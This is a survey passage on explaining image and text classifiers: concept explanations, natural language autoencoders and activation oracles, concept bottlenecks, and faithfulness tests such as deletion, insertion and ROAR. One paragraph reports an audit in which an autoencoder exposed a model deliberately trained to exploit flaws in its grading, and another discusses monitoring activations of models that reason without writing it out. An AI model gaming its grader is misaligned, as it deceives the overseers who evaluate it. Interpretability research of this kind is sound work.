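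Judging the examples by eye is also risky. A classifier trained on photographs of cats indoors might really use cushions, just as the wolf classifier used snow, so "cushions" may not be the mistake it looks like. Other phrases describe things that a photograph can hardly show. For a picture of bee-eaters, the explanations of two transformers included "pair bonding behavior" and "mating display", which Yamauchi and colleagues take as a sign that transformers use relations and context. The transformers may respond to two birds side by side, but the idea of bonding more likely came from a language model's knowledge of the species.

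TEXTER can explain any class, including one that the classifier didn't predict. When a classifier misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, the phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", and those for "water snake" included "slithering through vegetation". Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for limbs. This is plausible, but "twigs" wasn't among the phrases, and "slender antennae" would fit any description of a stick insect. Covering the twigs would be a simple way to test the inference. TEXTER always returns the three best phrases on its list, even if none fits.

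### Translating activations into text

A language model also resembles a classifier, since it scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. Researchers have trained other language models to translate its activations directly into free text. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* rebuilds the activation from that description. Nobody can look up what an activation encodes, so Anthropic judges an explanation by how accurately the activation can be rebuilt from it.

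Both copies first practise on text summaries, which keeps the verbalizer's writing readable. Further training then rewards accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The actual score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

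Paraphrasing the text, reordering it or translating it into French reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the information is in its ordinary meaning rather than in a private code between the two copies. But the details are often false, and training didn't make these errors rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable.

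A deeper objection is that the translator may supply content from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier translators on questions such as which currency a country uses. A translator that read the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 was right 64 percent of the time on average, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the input text. For a second model, Ministral, the translator was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent using the text alone.

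Li and colleagues then trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the recovered text. This method scored 82 percent on currencies, compared with the translator's 79, but did worse than the translator on athletes' positions. A translator could therefore pass many of these tests by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. When the translator had learned facts that the model under study had not, it made up answers from what it had learned.

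Comparing models on the same text can partly answer this objection. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different word. This is the same test as swapping the review classifiers. On identical text, a verbalizer trained only on the original model named the right word at 12 to 25 percent of positions. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's general knowledge can explain why the answer changed with the model.

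Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report causal evidence. They asked a model for an odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were penalised, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The effect is fragile, since the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur in the public version of the model.

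They concede that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains. One of their successes shows how hard this is to rule out. Their autoencoder helped to expose a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in its grading, and its explanations sometimes named the fictitious study from which the model had learned about those flaws. The autoencoder's training text never mentioned the study, but the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model and so already contained knowledge of it. Whether an explanation drew on the activation or on the verbalizer's existing knowledge hardly matters to an auditor, since both came from the model, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what the model was using at a particular word.

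*Activation oracles*, which answer questions about activations, have similar problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent, and they suspect that the oracle makes up an answer from cues in the question. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), the answers don't indicate how certain they are, and an earlier test found about half of them too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues improved the training in four ways, which made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

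Anthropic uses translation tools anyway, and the alternative, reading only what a model writes, may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they treated the verbalizer's text as hypotheses to check by other methods. That seems sensible, because following up a false lead only takes some time, and a false explanation may go unnoticed if nobody checks it.

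### What a sentence can express

Sentences can express several things that a heatmap can't. All of these are true of the original review classifier:

| What the sentence expresses | Example |
|---|---|
| absence | "Rude waiter" is unfavourable because "tasty" is missing. |
| relation | "Rude" costs an extra point when "waiter" also occurs. |
| degree | The burger review would stay favourable unless its penalties rose from 2 points to 3. |
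| contrast | It is favourable and not unfavourable because "tasty" adds more than the other words take away. |

A heatmap uses darker shading to show larger contributions, but it doesn't show how close the decision was or how strongly a property was present, such as whether a bird's throat was bright red or faintly red.

Existing methods use little of this freedom. Guo and colleagues' template lists only what a bird "has". The pipeline and TEXTER both select the neurons that contributed most to the class, so neither is designed to explain when a classification depended on a missing feature. Guo and colleagues do express contrast, by comparing the phrases for two classes. For one Tree Sparrow that the network misclassified as a Chipping Sparrow, the phrases were the same except that "long tail" had replaced "black throat". The researchers concluded that the network had wrongly learned to treat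 a long tail as distinctive.

Because sentences can express more, they can also be wrong in more ways, and good prose doesn't help readers notice. A language model learns to write fluently from other text, not from the classifier. If GPT-4 received the neurons for the wrong photograph, it would presumably write an equally fluent paragraph. In Wojciechowski and colleagues' study, captions and pipeline explanations had the same fluency rating, and the captions were easier to understand, but the captions were far less useful for finding the neurons behind a decision. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with an open model, Llama 3 70B, the texts contained significantly more unsupported claims and omissions, yet people's ratings of overall quality didn't fall.

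A definite claim about the classifier is a better sign of a good explanation than fluency. A reader can easily check "The word 'tasty' adds 3 points" by deleting that word and seeing how the score changes, but can't use "The reviewer enjoyed the food" to predict what the classifier would do with any other review.

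## Combining heatmaps with concepts and text

A heatmap over a zebra doesn't show whether the stripes mattered, while a high score for "striped" identifies the concept but not where the classifier found it. Some methods try to show both the location and the meaning of the evidence by putting a heatmap next to a sentence, drawing a separate heatmap for each concept, or describing how concepts in different places relate to one another. These combinations are useful only if the location and the description refer to the same evidence and the classifier used that evidence to make its prediction.

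### A heatmap beside a sentence

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built an early system of this kind. It answers questions about photographs and recognises activities such as mowing a lawn. Asked whether a meal with a hot dog is healthy, it answers no, highlights the hot dog and mentions it in a sentence. It works in three steps:

1. The answering part computes an attention map, a 14 × 14 grid of weights over the image, and chooses an answer from the weighted image features.
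2. The explaining part takes the image, the question and the chosen answer, and computes a second attention map. This is the heatmap that the user sees.
3. A text generator writes a sentence from the image features weighted by the second map, together with the question and the answer.

The generator's direct image input passes through the second map, so the heatmap and the sentence are somewhat connected. But the generator also receives the question and the answer, so the map doesn't guarantee that connection. The generator could learn that healthy meals usually contain vegetables and write that without relying much on the picture.

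The connection to the decision is even weaker, because the answer came from the first map. Park and colleagues compared both maps with regions that people had marked as evidence. For questions, the rank correlation with the human regions was 0.22 for the answering map and 0.34 for the explaining map. For activities, it was 0.01 and 0.39. They present this as a success, because learning to write explanations also taught the system to point at sensible evidence. But it means users see a plausible map, while the map used for the decision may look quite different. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the model "need not attend to the same evidence" when justifying a decision as when making it.

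The explanations still helped people detect mistakes. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system had been right. For activities, they were correct 51.5 percent of the time without an explanation, 76.5 percent with explanations from a text-only version and 80.5 percent with both text and heatmap. Much of this gain probably came from sentences that revealed the system's answer. If the system mistakes another activity for vacuuming, its sentence will describe a vacuum cleaner, even if nothing like one influenced the decision.

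Heatmaps and text complement each other. When asked whether a surfer was leaning forward, the system generated text that said only that he was riding a wave, but its heatmap showed his posture. When asked whether it was cloudy, the system highlighted patches of sky, which was ambiguous on its own, but its text described the sky as clear blue.

*AnswerMap* (2026) proposes two tests for heatmaps of models that answer questions about images. The first asks the model to point at the relevant object and checks whether the point falls where the heatmap is high. The second deletes the highlighted region and checks whether a correct answer changes more often than when a random region of the same size is deleted. The second test is more informative about the decision, since a model could point consistently at something it didn't use.

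### Splitting one heatmap into many

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network. At a chosen layer, concept relevance propagation keeps one channel's share of the score (a channel is a filter and its feature map), sets the other shares to zero, and continues back to the pixels.

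Suppose LRP traces a "dog" score of 10 back to a layer, where it assigns 6 to a channel that responds to fur and 4 to one that responds to eyes. Passing only the 6 back to the input produces a heatmap for fur, and passing back only the 4 produces one for eyes. The two add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap, so they inherit any flaw in how LRP distributes the score.

To find out what a channel responds to, the method collects the pictures in which the channel contributed most to a class score and crops them to the relevant part. A person then names what the cropped pictures have in common. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly covered the head. The separate heatmaps showed a "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head and "dots" on the body, and the dots contributed most. Achtibat and colleagues say these names reflect their subjective reading of the examples.

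One of their cases shows why a single name for a filter can be inadequate. A network trained on ImageNet recognised a safe partly by a watermark across the picture. Filter 361, one of those responsible, responded to thin white lettering, and it contributed to several other classes whose pictures had similar watermarks, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". But the same filter also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. The name "watermark" therefore fits the filter in only some photographs, even if its heatmap is in the right place every time. Switching off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark lowered the network's confidence in "safe" but didn't change the decision.

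Achtibat and colleagues also trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the image. They asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| concept relevance propagation | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

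Participants did best with the concept explanations, though they found them the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident. However, everyone knew in advance to look for the border, so the study doesn't show that people would notice a cue they didn't suspect.

### SALF-CBM, step by step

A bottleneck can produce the location and the meaning in one calculation, and then base the decision on it. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, do this with SALF-CBM, a spatially aware version of the label-free concept bottleneck. It keeps the early layers of an existing network, called the backbone, and replaces the end:

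1. A language model lists visual concepts for the classes, and a filter removes unsuitable ones. For ImageNet, 4,741 remain.
2. CLIP rates how well each concept fits each point of a 7 × 7 grid on every training image, with the same red circles as in language-anchored decomposition.
3. A new layer learns to turn the backbone's activations at each grid point into concept scores that follow CLIP's ratings. The scores for one concept across the grid form its concept map.
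4. The network pools each map into a single score for the whole image.
5. A final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pooled scores. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so only a few concepts affect each class.

Suppose each point in a 2 × 2 grid has two activations, a₁ and a₂. Suppose also that the third step has learned to compute "flashing light" as 2a₁ − a₂ and "metal pole" as a₂, and that pooling takes the average.

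| Grid point | (a₁, a₂) | Flashing light | Metal pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| top right | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| bottom left | (0, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| bottom right | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

If the score for "traffic light" is 2 × "flashing light" + 1 × "metal pole", it comes to 3. If the score for "parking meter" is 4 × "metal pole", it comes to 4, and the classifier chooses "parking meter". "Flashing light" contributes 2 to the "traffic light" score, and we can divide that among the grid points as 1.5, 0.5, −1 and 1. The heatmap and the concept's contribution are the same numbers before and after adding up. (The real system also rescales the pooled scores using their averages and spread in the training data.)

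A user can edit the maps too. Raising "flashing light" from 3 to 7 at the top left raises its average to 2 and the "traffic light" score to 5, which reverses the decision. Benou and Riklin Raviv did something similar with a real photograph of traffic lights that their network had classified as a parking meter. The strongest concepts in the region with the lights concerned street signs. Raising "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" there corrected the prediction. This shows which concepts the final layer needed, but not that the original maps described the photograph correctly. A still photograph cannot show an ability to change colour, so that score must measure something else.

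The accuracy cost is small. These are percentages of correct predictions:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | SALF-CBM, all weights | SALF-CBM, few weights | Earlier label-free bottleneck, few weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds (CUB) | 76.7 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| scenes (Places365) | 48.6 | 49.4 | 46.7 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.3 | 75.3 | 72.0 |

These results give little evidence about whether the concepts are correct. With average pooling, every step after the backbone is linear, so a class score is still a weighted sum of the backbone's averaged activations, as it was in the original network. On ImageNet, the backbone supplies 2,048 averaged activations to 4,741 concepts, so the bottleneck need not lose any information. The version with all its weights could match the original network even if someone shuffled the concept names.

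Benou and Riklin Raviv tested how well the maps locate things by using them to separate objects from their backgrounds. SALF-CBM labelled 76.9 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 73.0 for the best of six heatmap methods and 71.3 for Grad-CAM. It came second on mean average precision (85.3 against 88.4). The concepts were the names of whole classes, so the test doesn't show that a map for "beak" falls on the beak. The test also gives higher scores to maps that cover the object, even though the map should cover the snow if a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them.

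The division among grid points is exact, but the activations at one point can depend on a large part of the image. So in the example, the 3 at the top left might partly reflect something at the bottom right of the photograph.

### Adding concept maps to an existing classifier

SALF-CBM explains the new network it creates, whereas *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a branch that learns to imitate CLIP from the classifier's activations. The branch can then score any phrase. CE-FAM locates a concept by applying Grad-CAM to the branch's score for the phrase instead of to a class score. To measure the concept's contribution, it finds the channels that matter most for the phrase, replaces them one by one with an average value, and records how far the class score falls.

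Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the locations with regions outlined by people. They scored each map on a scale where 0 is a random map and 1 a perfect one, and counted scores above 0.5 as hits. When they took the best of four candidate maps per concept, the hit rate was 44 percent for objects, 26 for materials, 19 for parts and 11 for colours. The average was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for the best competing method, but the method needed the human outlines to pick the best candidate. With only its own first choice, it averaged 15 percent. Locations were least reliable for parts and colours, although these are the details a concept explanation usually adds to the name of the object.

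A concept's contribution can be right even if its location is wrong. When a classifier mistook an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and covering the yellow regions corrected the prediction. But Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that, in general, there are no true values to check contributions against.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine concept maps with LRP. A language model proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program finds them in pictures. The method takes the average activations of segments that show the attribute and subtracts the average for other segments, which gives a direction like the ones in TCAV. It then makes a heatmap in three steps:

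1. Score each location by how well its activations match the concept's direction.
2. Multiply that by the LRP relevance of the matching channels, so a location stands out only if it resembles the concept and also contributed to the class.
3. Blank out the concept's region, measure the proportional fall in the class probability, and use that as the concept's weight when adding the maps together.

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the weight is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

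On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, restoring pixels in the order given by ConEx scored 59.1, against 58.0 for the best of eight heatmap methods and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. Deleting them scored 8.5, against 9.5 and 12.7, where lower is better. ConEx has an advantage on the deletion test because its third step already measures the effect of removing parts of the image. It also did slightly better than its rivals on artificial birds, from which researchers can cleanly remove a beak or a wing.

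Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts which make sense to people help exclude spurious cues, but an explanation that excludes these cues could hide what the classifier relies on. ConEx selects concepts partly by how well they cover the object itself, so it might highlight a wolf's ears and fur even if the classifier relies on snow. The full method also works only for convolutional networks, although Elisha and colleagues can compute concept directions for transformers.

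### The right name in the wrong place

A concept score can be correct even when the evidence for it comes from the wrong part of the image. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng et al., 2026) describes a concept embedding model that correctly predicted a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, but its evidence for the shade peaked on the lamp's stem and its evidence for the leg peaked on the background. Lamps with stems usually have shades, so training on image-level labels does not favor using the shade over the stem. A user who sees only the score would not notice the error, and correcting the score would not change how the network computes it next time.

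Concept bottlenecks often seem to predict a concept correctly while relying on the wrong part of the image. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, found consistently weak localisation in bottlenecks trained on labelled concepts, even when they predicted concepts and classes accurately. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* examined only concepts that its bird models had predicted correctly. Under a strict threshold, the evidence for a concept peaked near the right body part 42 percent of the time when every bird of a species had the same training labels, and 48 percent when the labels described the individual photograph. The models computed each concept score from small patches, which limits how much of the image a score can draw on but doesn't control which part it uses.

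Yan and colleagues address the problem during training, using outlines of the concepts' regions. They reward a network for finding evidence inside the outline. They also train the concept score to fall more when that region is blurred than when a similar-sized region elsewhere on the object is blurred. On six datasets, this improved a measure of correct localisation by 9 to 42 percentage points over the best of twelve other bottlenecks. With concept labels and outlines for 5 percent of the training images, the method still beat them by 3 to 29 points, and its classification accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully labelled version.

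Locating a concept more precisely doesn't correct a wrong name for it. If a network's "striped" score responds to a horse-like outline instead of stripes, its map will still cover the zebra. Outlines of regions can separate a beak from a wing, but not two properties of the same beak, such as its colour and its shape. Separating those requires changing one property while keeping the other fixed. *SL-CBM* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for a concept's map, and a map can meet either one without the other. The highlighted area should contain the concept, and it should preserve the information needed for the class prediction.

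### Relations between located concepts

Pooling a concept map discards the positions of its activations. In the traffic-light example, swapping the top-left and bottom-right activations would change the heatmaps but not the class scores. If a classifier depends on the relative positions of concepts, viewers have to infer that themselves from the list of concepts and heatmaps.

CoReX expresses such arrangements as rules. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, use concept relevance propagation to find the most relevant concepts in a set of images, draw a polygon around each, and record relations between the polygons, such as direction, distance and overlap. A rule-learning program then looks for combinations that occur in images the network assigned to one class and not in those it assigned to another. It starts from one image, generalises its description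 as far as it can, sets aside the images that the rule covers, and repeats the process with the rest. One rule for telling teapots from vases is

is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle))

or in English, "A is a teapot if its spout is to the right of its handle, and both count in favour of the class". This covers only teapots that face right, and other rules have to cover the rest. A person supplies names such as "spout" after looking at examples.

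The rules agreed with the networks on 98.6 to 100 percent of images. Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured this agreement on the images from which the program learned the rules, which makes the result less impressive. A better test is to switch off the concepts that the rules mention. Finzel and colleagues first switched off concepts with low relevance, then the rule concepts as well, and measured accuracy by F1, which has a maximum of 1.

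| Task | Low-relevance concepts off | Rule concepts off too |
|---|---|---|
| normal or scrambled faces | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| women or men | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| healthy or cancerous tissue | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| teapots or vases (training images) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The face network clearly needed the concepts in its rules, although switching off the same number of other relevant concepts would have been a useful comparison. The teapot network still separated teapots from vases perfectly without any of the ten concepts in its rules, so "the spout is right of the handle" may describe the teapots better than it describes the network. The network also recognised one teapot whose spout wasn't among its most relevant concepts.

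Switching off concepts also doesn't test the relation between them. Testing that would require moving the spout without changing anything else. The scrambled faces come close to this test, because both classes contain the same eyes, noses and mouths in different positions. A network that tells the classes apart must be using the arrangement in some form, unless the scrambling left other traces.

Four bird experts ranked explanations by how useful they seemed for telling species apart. They ranked CoReX's combination of heatmaps and rules above either one alone, and roughly level with official species descriptions. The experts agreed fairly well about sparrows (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all about blackbirds (0.18).

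In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) instead build the combination of concepts into the classifier. They cut an image into patches and use matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does, to find recurring patterns. Each pattern becomes a node in a graph. The node holds the average of the patches' features, weighted by how strongly each patch shows the pattern. A small network passes information between all the nodes, then predicts the class. The explanation lists the active patterns, the patches that show them and how sensitive the prediction is to each pattern. People add descriptions of the patterns, such as "lesion-boundary-like", afterwards.

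This didn't reduce accuracy compared with an ordinary ResNet-50. On three sets of skin images, the AUC rose from 0.89 to 0.92, from 0.90 to 0.96 and from 0.83 to 0.87. The second set has only 200 images, and the ordinary network's results on it varied widely between runs. On the third set, a different ordinary network scored 0.90, better than the graph's 0.87. Replacing the graph with a weighted sum lowered the AUC on the first set from 0.92 to 0.85, so combining the patterns evidently helps.

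The importance scores are also informative. Across four datasets, removing patterns in order of importance damaged predictions 10 to 16 points more than removing them at random. Restoring them in that order improved predictions 5 to 10 points more than restoring them at random.

But the graph can't represent "right of". The network processes each patch separately and averages the results, so rearranging the patches wouldn't change the prediction. The graph does use connections that capture which patterns occur together, but its explanation doesn't show them. CoReX's explanations, by contrast, can include a spatial relation that the classifier may not use.

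## Testing whether an explanation is true of the classifier

A faithful explanation should help people predict how the classifier will respond to a change in its input or activations. Researchers can therefore test any kind of explanation by using it to predict the effect of such a change, then making the change and running the classifier again.

The two review classifiers that share the topic explanation "food +2.4, service −1.4" show how this works. The first is s = 3·tasty − rude − waiter × rude, and the second is s′ = (8/3)·tasty − (5/3)·waiter. Their scores for "tasty burgers, rude waiter" respond differently to the same changes:

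| Change to the review | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| remove "rude" | 3 | 1 |
| remove "waiter" | 2 | 2.67 |
| remove "tasty" | −2 | −1.67 |

If "service −1.4" means that the classifier penalises rudeness, removing "rude" should raise the score. The score rises from 1 to 3 in the first classifier but stays at 1 in the second, so this reading is true only of the first.

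Testers also have to decide in advance what an explanation implies about the classifier's output. In the first classifier, "rude" has a Shapley value of −1.5, but removing it raises the score by 2, because a Shapley value averages a word's effect over different subsets of the other words. Many tests avoid this problem by using only the explanation's ranking of the inputs.

Making the change is a stricter test than randomising a network's weights, and the impossibility theorem doesn't rule it out.

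### Deletion and insertion

The usual tests for heatmaps follow the procedures in *RISE* (2018). In the deletion test, a program sets the highest-scoring pixels to zero, a few at a time, and records the class probability after each step. The insertion test starts with an uninformative image, usually a blurred copy, and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. The result of either test is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average probability:

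score = (1/K) Σₖ p(xₖ)

where xₖ is the image after step k and K is the number of steps. A good heatmap should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

For the burger review and the first classifier, the Shapley values rank "tasty" first, then "waiter", then "rude". Deleting the words in that order gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50, so the deletion score is 0.30. The reverse order gives 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50, for a much worse score of 0.80.

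Sarpong and Commey describe two related measures for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. With "tasty" as the top word, comprehensiveness is 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61. Sufficiency is 0.73 − 0.95 = −0.22, because "tasty" alone gets a higher probability than the full review.

Deletion and insertion can favour different methods. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, report these scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

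| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |

Integrated gradients score best on the deletion test and worst on the insertion test. This may be because they often highlight scattered pixels. Blackening scattered pixels damages the whole picture, but restoring a few of them doesn't produce anything recognisable.

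Sometimes no ranking of the words gives the best set to keep at every size. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points for "great" and 3 points if "not" and "bad" both occur. The best single word to keep is "great", but the best pair is "not" and "bad", which leaves "great" out. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that if the best set of each size contains the smaller ones, the ranking with the best area gives all of them.

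A method also has an advantage on tests that work the way it does. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method called Value Zeroing should in theory do best when the test measures changes in probability, because the method computes its scores by zeroing features and measuring the effect.

### Inputs unlike the training data

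A photograph with half of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the class probability falls, the blacked-out pixels may have been important evidence, or the classifier may handle unfamiliar images badly.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. The altered pictures still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network couldn't use it.

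The choice of replacement matters even for a linear classifier. Suppose one input has weight 2 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 3. Setting them to zero removes 2 and 3 points, so the second input looks more important. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 instead changes the score by 1 and 0.5 points on average, so the first looks more important. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear classifiers, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best methods on the deletion test with zeros, while the plain gradient is among the best with added noise. They also found that changing the replacement substantially changed the ranking of more than 15 heatmap methods on ResNet-50.

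Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. The test therefore mostly rewarded methods that quickly made a strange image look normal. MorphoSHAP's advantage over superpixels came from an insertion test, so it may partly reflect this effect.

Filling deleted parts of an image with realistic content can restore the information the deletion was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow and the snow is deleted, an image generator will fill the gap with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead construct an image that brings the activations entering the network's last layer close to zero, and use its pixels as replacements. This removed more information than existing replacements while keeping the pictures closer to those the network was trained on, though it didn't eliminate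 the trade-off between the two.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own solution, called ROAR, is to retrain the network:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the heatmap method.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, five times for each setting.
4. Measure how far test accuracy falls. A larger fall means that the method found more informative pixels.

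By this measure, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were all worse than choosing pixels at random and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, did far better than random choice.

However, ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose "delicious" appears in every review that contains "tasty". If we delete "tasty" everywhere and retrain, the new classifier can use "delicious" and be just as accurate, even though the old one relied entirely on "tasty". Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. ROAR therefore shows whether the highlighted pixels contain information about the class that the rest of the picture lacks, not whether the original classifier used them.

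This also gives an advantage to heatmaps with large smooth patches, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small pictures. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed, while Grad-CAM did well. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing its heatmaps made the two about equal.

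*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, a horse-shaped hole is still good evidence of a horse. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another variant, which trains a substitute network on pictures with a random half of their pixels masked. This makes masked pictures familiar to the substitute, but it still isn't the original classifier.

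### The right output by another route

Even without retraining, a classifier can predict the right class from a picture for the wrong reason. Zhang and McMillan searched for the heatmaps with the highest insertion scores. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their heatmaps scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method they tested. The heatmaps were fragmented, and the same optimisation could make networks predict a requested class from an entirely black picture. This worked for 93 to 100 percent of targets, depending on the network.

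To find out what was happening, they switched off the channels that most supported the original prediction for each photograph, one after another, until the class probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The optimised heatmaps kept 82 percent of their insertion score, while the other methods kept between 38 and 46 percent. With the optimised heatmaps, the restored pixels were evidently producing the class through parts of the network that had contributed little to the original decision.

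The optimised heatmaps had the worst score of any method on the ordinary deletion test, 0.207, which gave some warning. But a single score can be misleading once someone optimises for it. Møller and colleagues also optimise these curves, by training a second network to produce the heatmaps. Their heatmaps did well on several other tests, including weight randomisation, but those tests don't check the internal route. A network that has to explain many pictures is probably less able to exploit the peculiarities of one, though that needs testing.

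Switching off channels, like altering the input, can put the network in a state that no real picture would produce. In a similar test on a transformer, which masked patches of the image, the optimised heatmaps scored almost the same as those from two established methods.

### Testing the description of a neuron

When an explanation describes a neuron in words, we can test whether the neuron responds to what the words describe. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, do this in three steps:

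1. Give the description to an image generator and produce a set of pictures, typically 50.
2. Record the neuron's activation for these pictures and for ordinary control photographs.
3. Compare every generated picture with every control photograph, and calculate how often the generated one activates the neuron more. This is the AUC.

If the generated pictures give activations of 5 and 3 and the control pictures give 4 and 1, the generated picture has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A description unrelated to the neuron should get an AUC of about 0.5.

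Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are the names of their classes. In four networks, correct names scored 0.98 to 0.99 on average and random names scored 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested descriptions of neurons in late hidden layers of six networks. Descriptions from CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from a large list of words, averaged 0.78 to 0.95. Those from MILAN averaged 0.44 to 0.65, which is close to chance. MILAN also supplies the phrases for Wojciechowski and colleagues' pipeline, so the pipeline's fluent explanations may often rest on poor descriptions.

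MILAN scored low in large part because its descriptions were vague. They included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are hard to turn into suitable pictures. A low score doesn't prove that such a description is false, because a neuron might respond to white areas but the generator might draw them badly. But "similar patterns" would be a poor explanation even with a perfect generator, because it doesn't indicate which pictures will activate the neuron.

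A high score can also be misleading. If a neuron responds to all dogs, "poodle" may get an AUC near 1, because pictures of poodles activate the neuron more than most controls do. CoSy tests whether pictures that fit the description activate the neuron. It doesn't test whether the pictures that activate the neuron fit the description, or whether the neuron contributed to a particular decision.

### Removing a named element

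Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, test the effect of named elements on individual decisions. Their method, DeX, explains why a classifier labelled a photograph "private". The classifier works on a list of numbers x that represents the photograph, in a space shared by images and text. DeX changes those numbers instead of editing the photograph:

1. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model extracts tags such as "woman" and "romantic moment".
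2. DeX forms every combination of up to three tags.
3. For each combination, it subtracts the numbers for a neutral phrase from those for a phrase with the tags, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction e.
4. It runs the classifier on x − e and keeps the combinations that change the label to "public".
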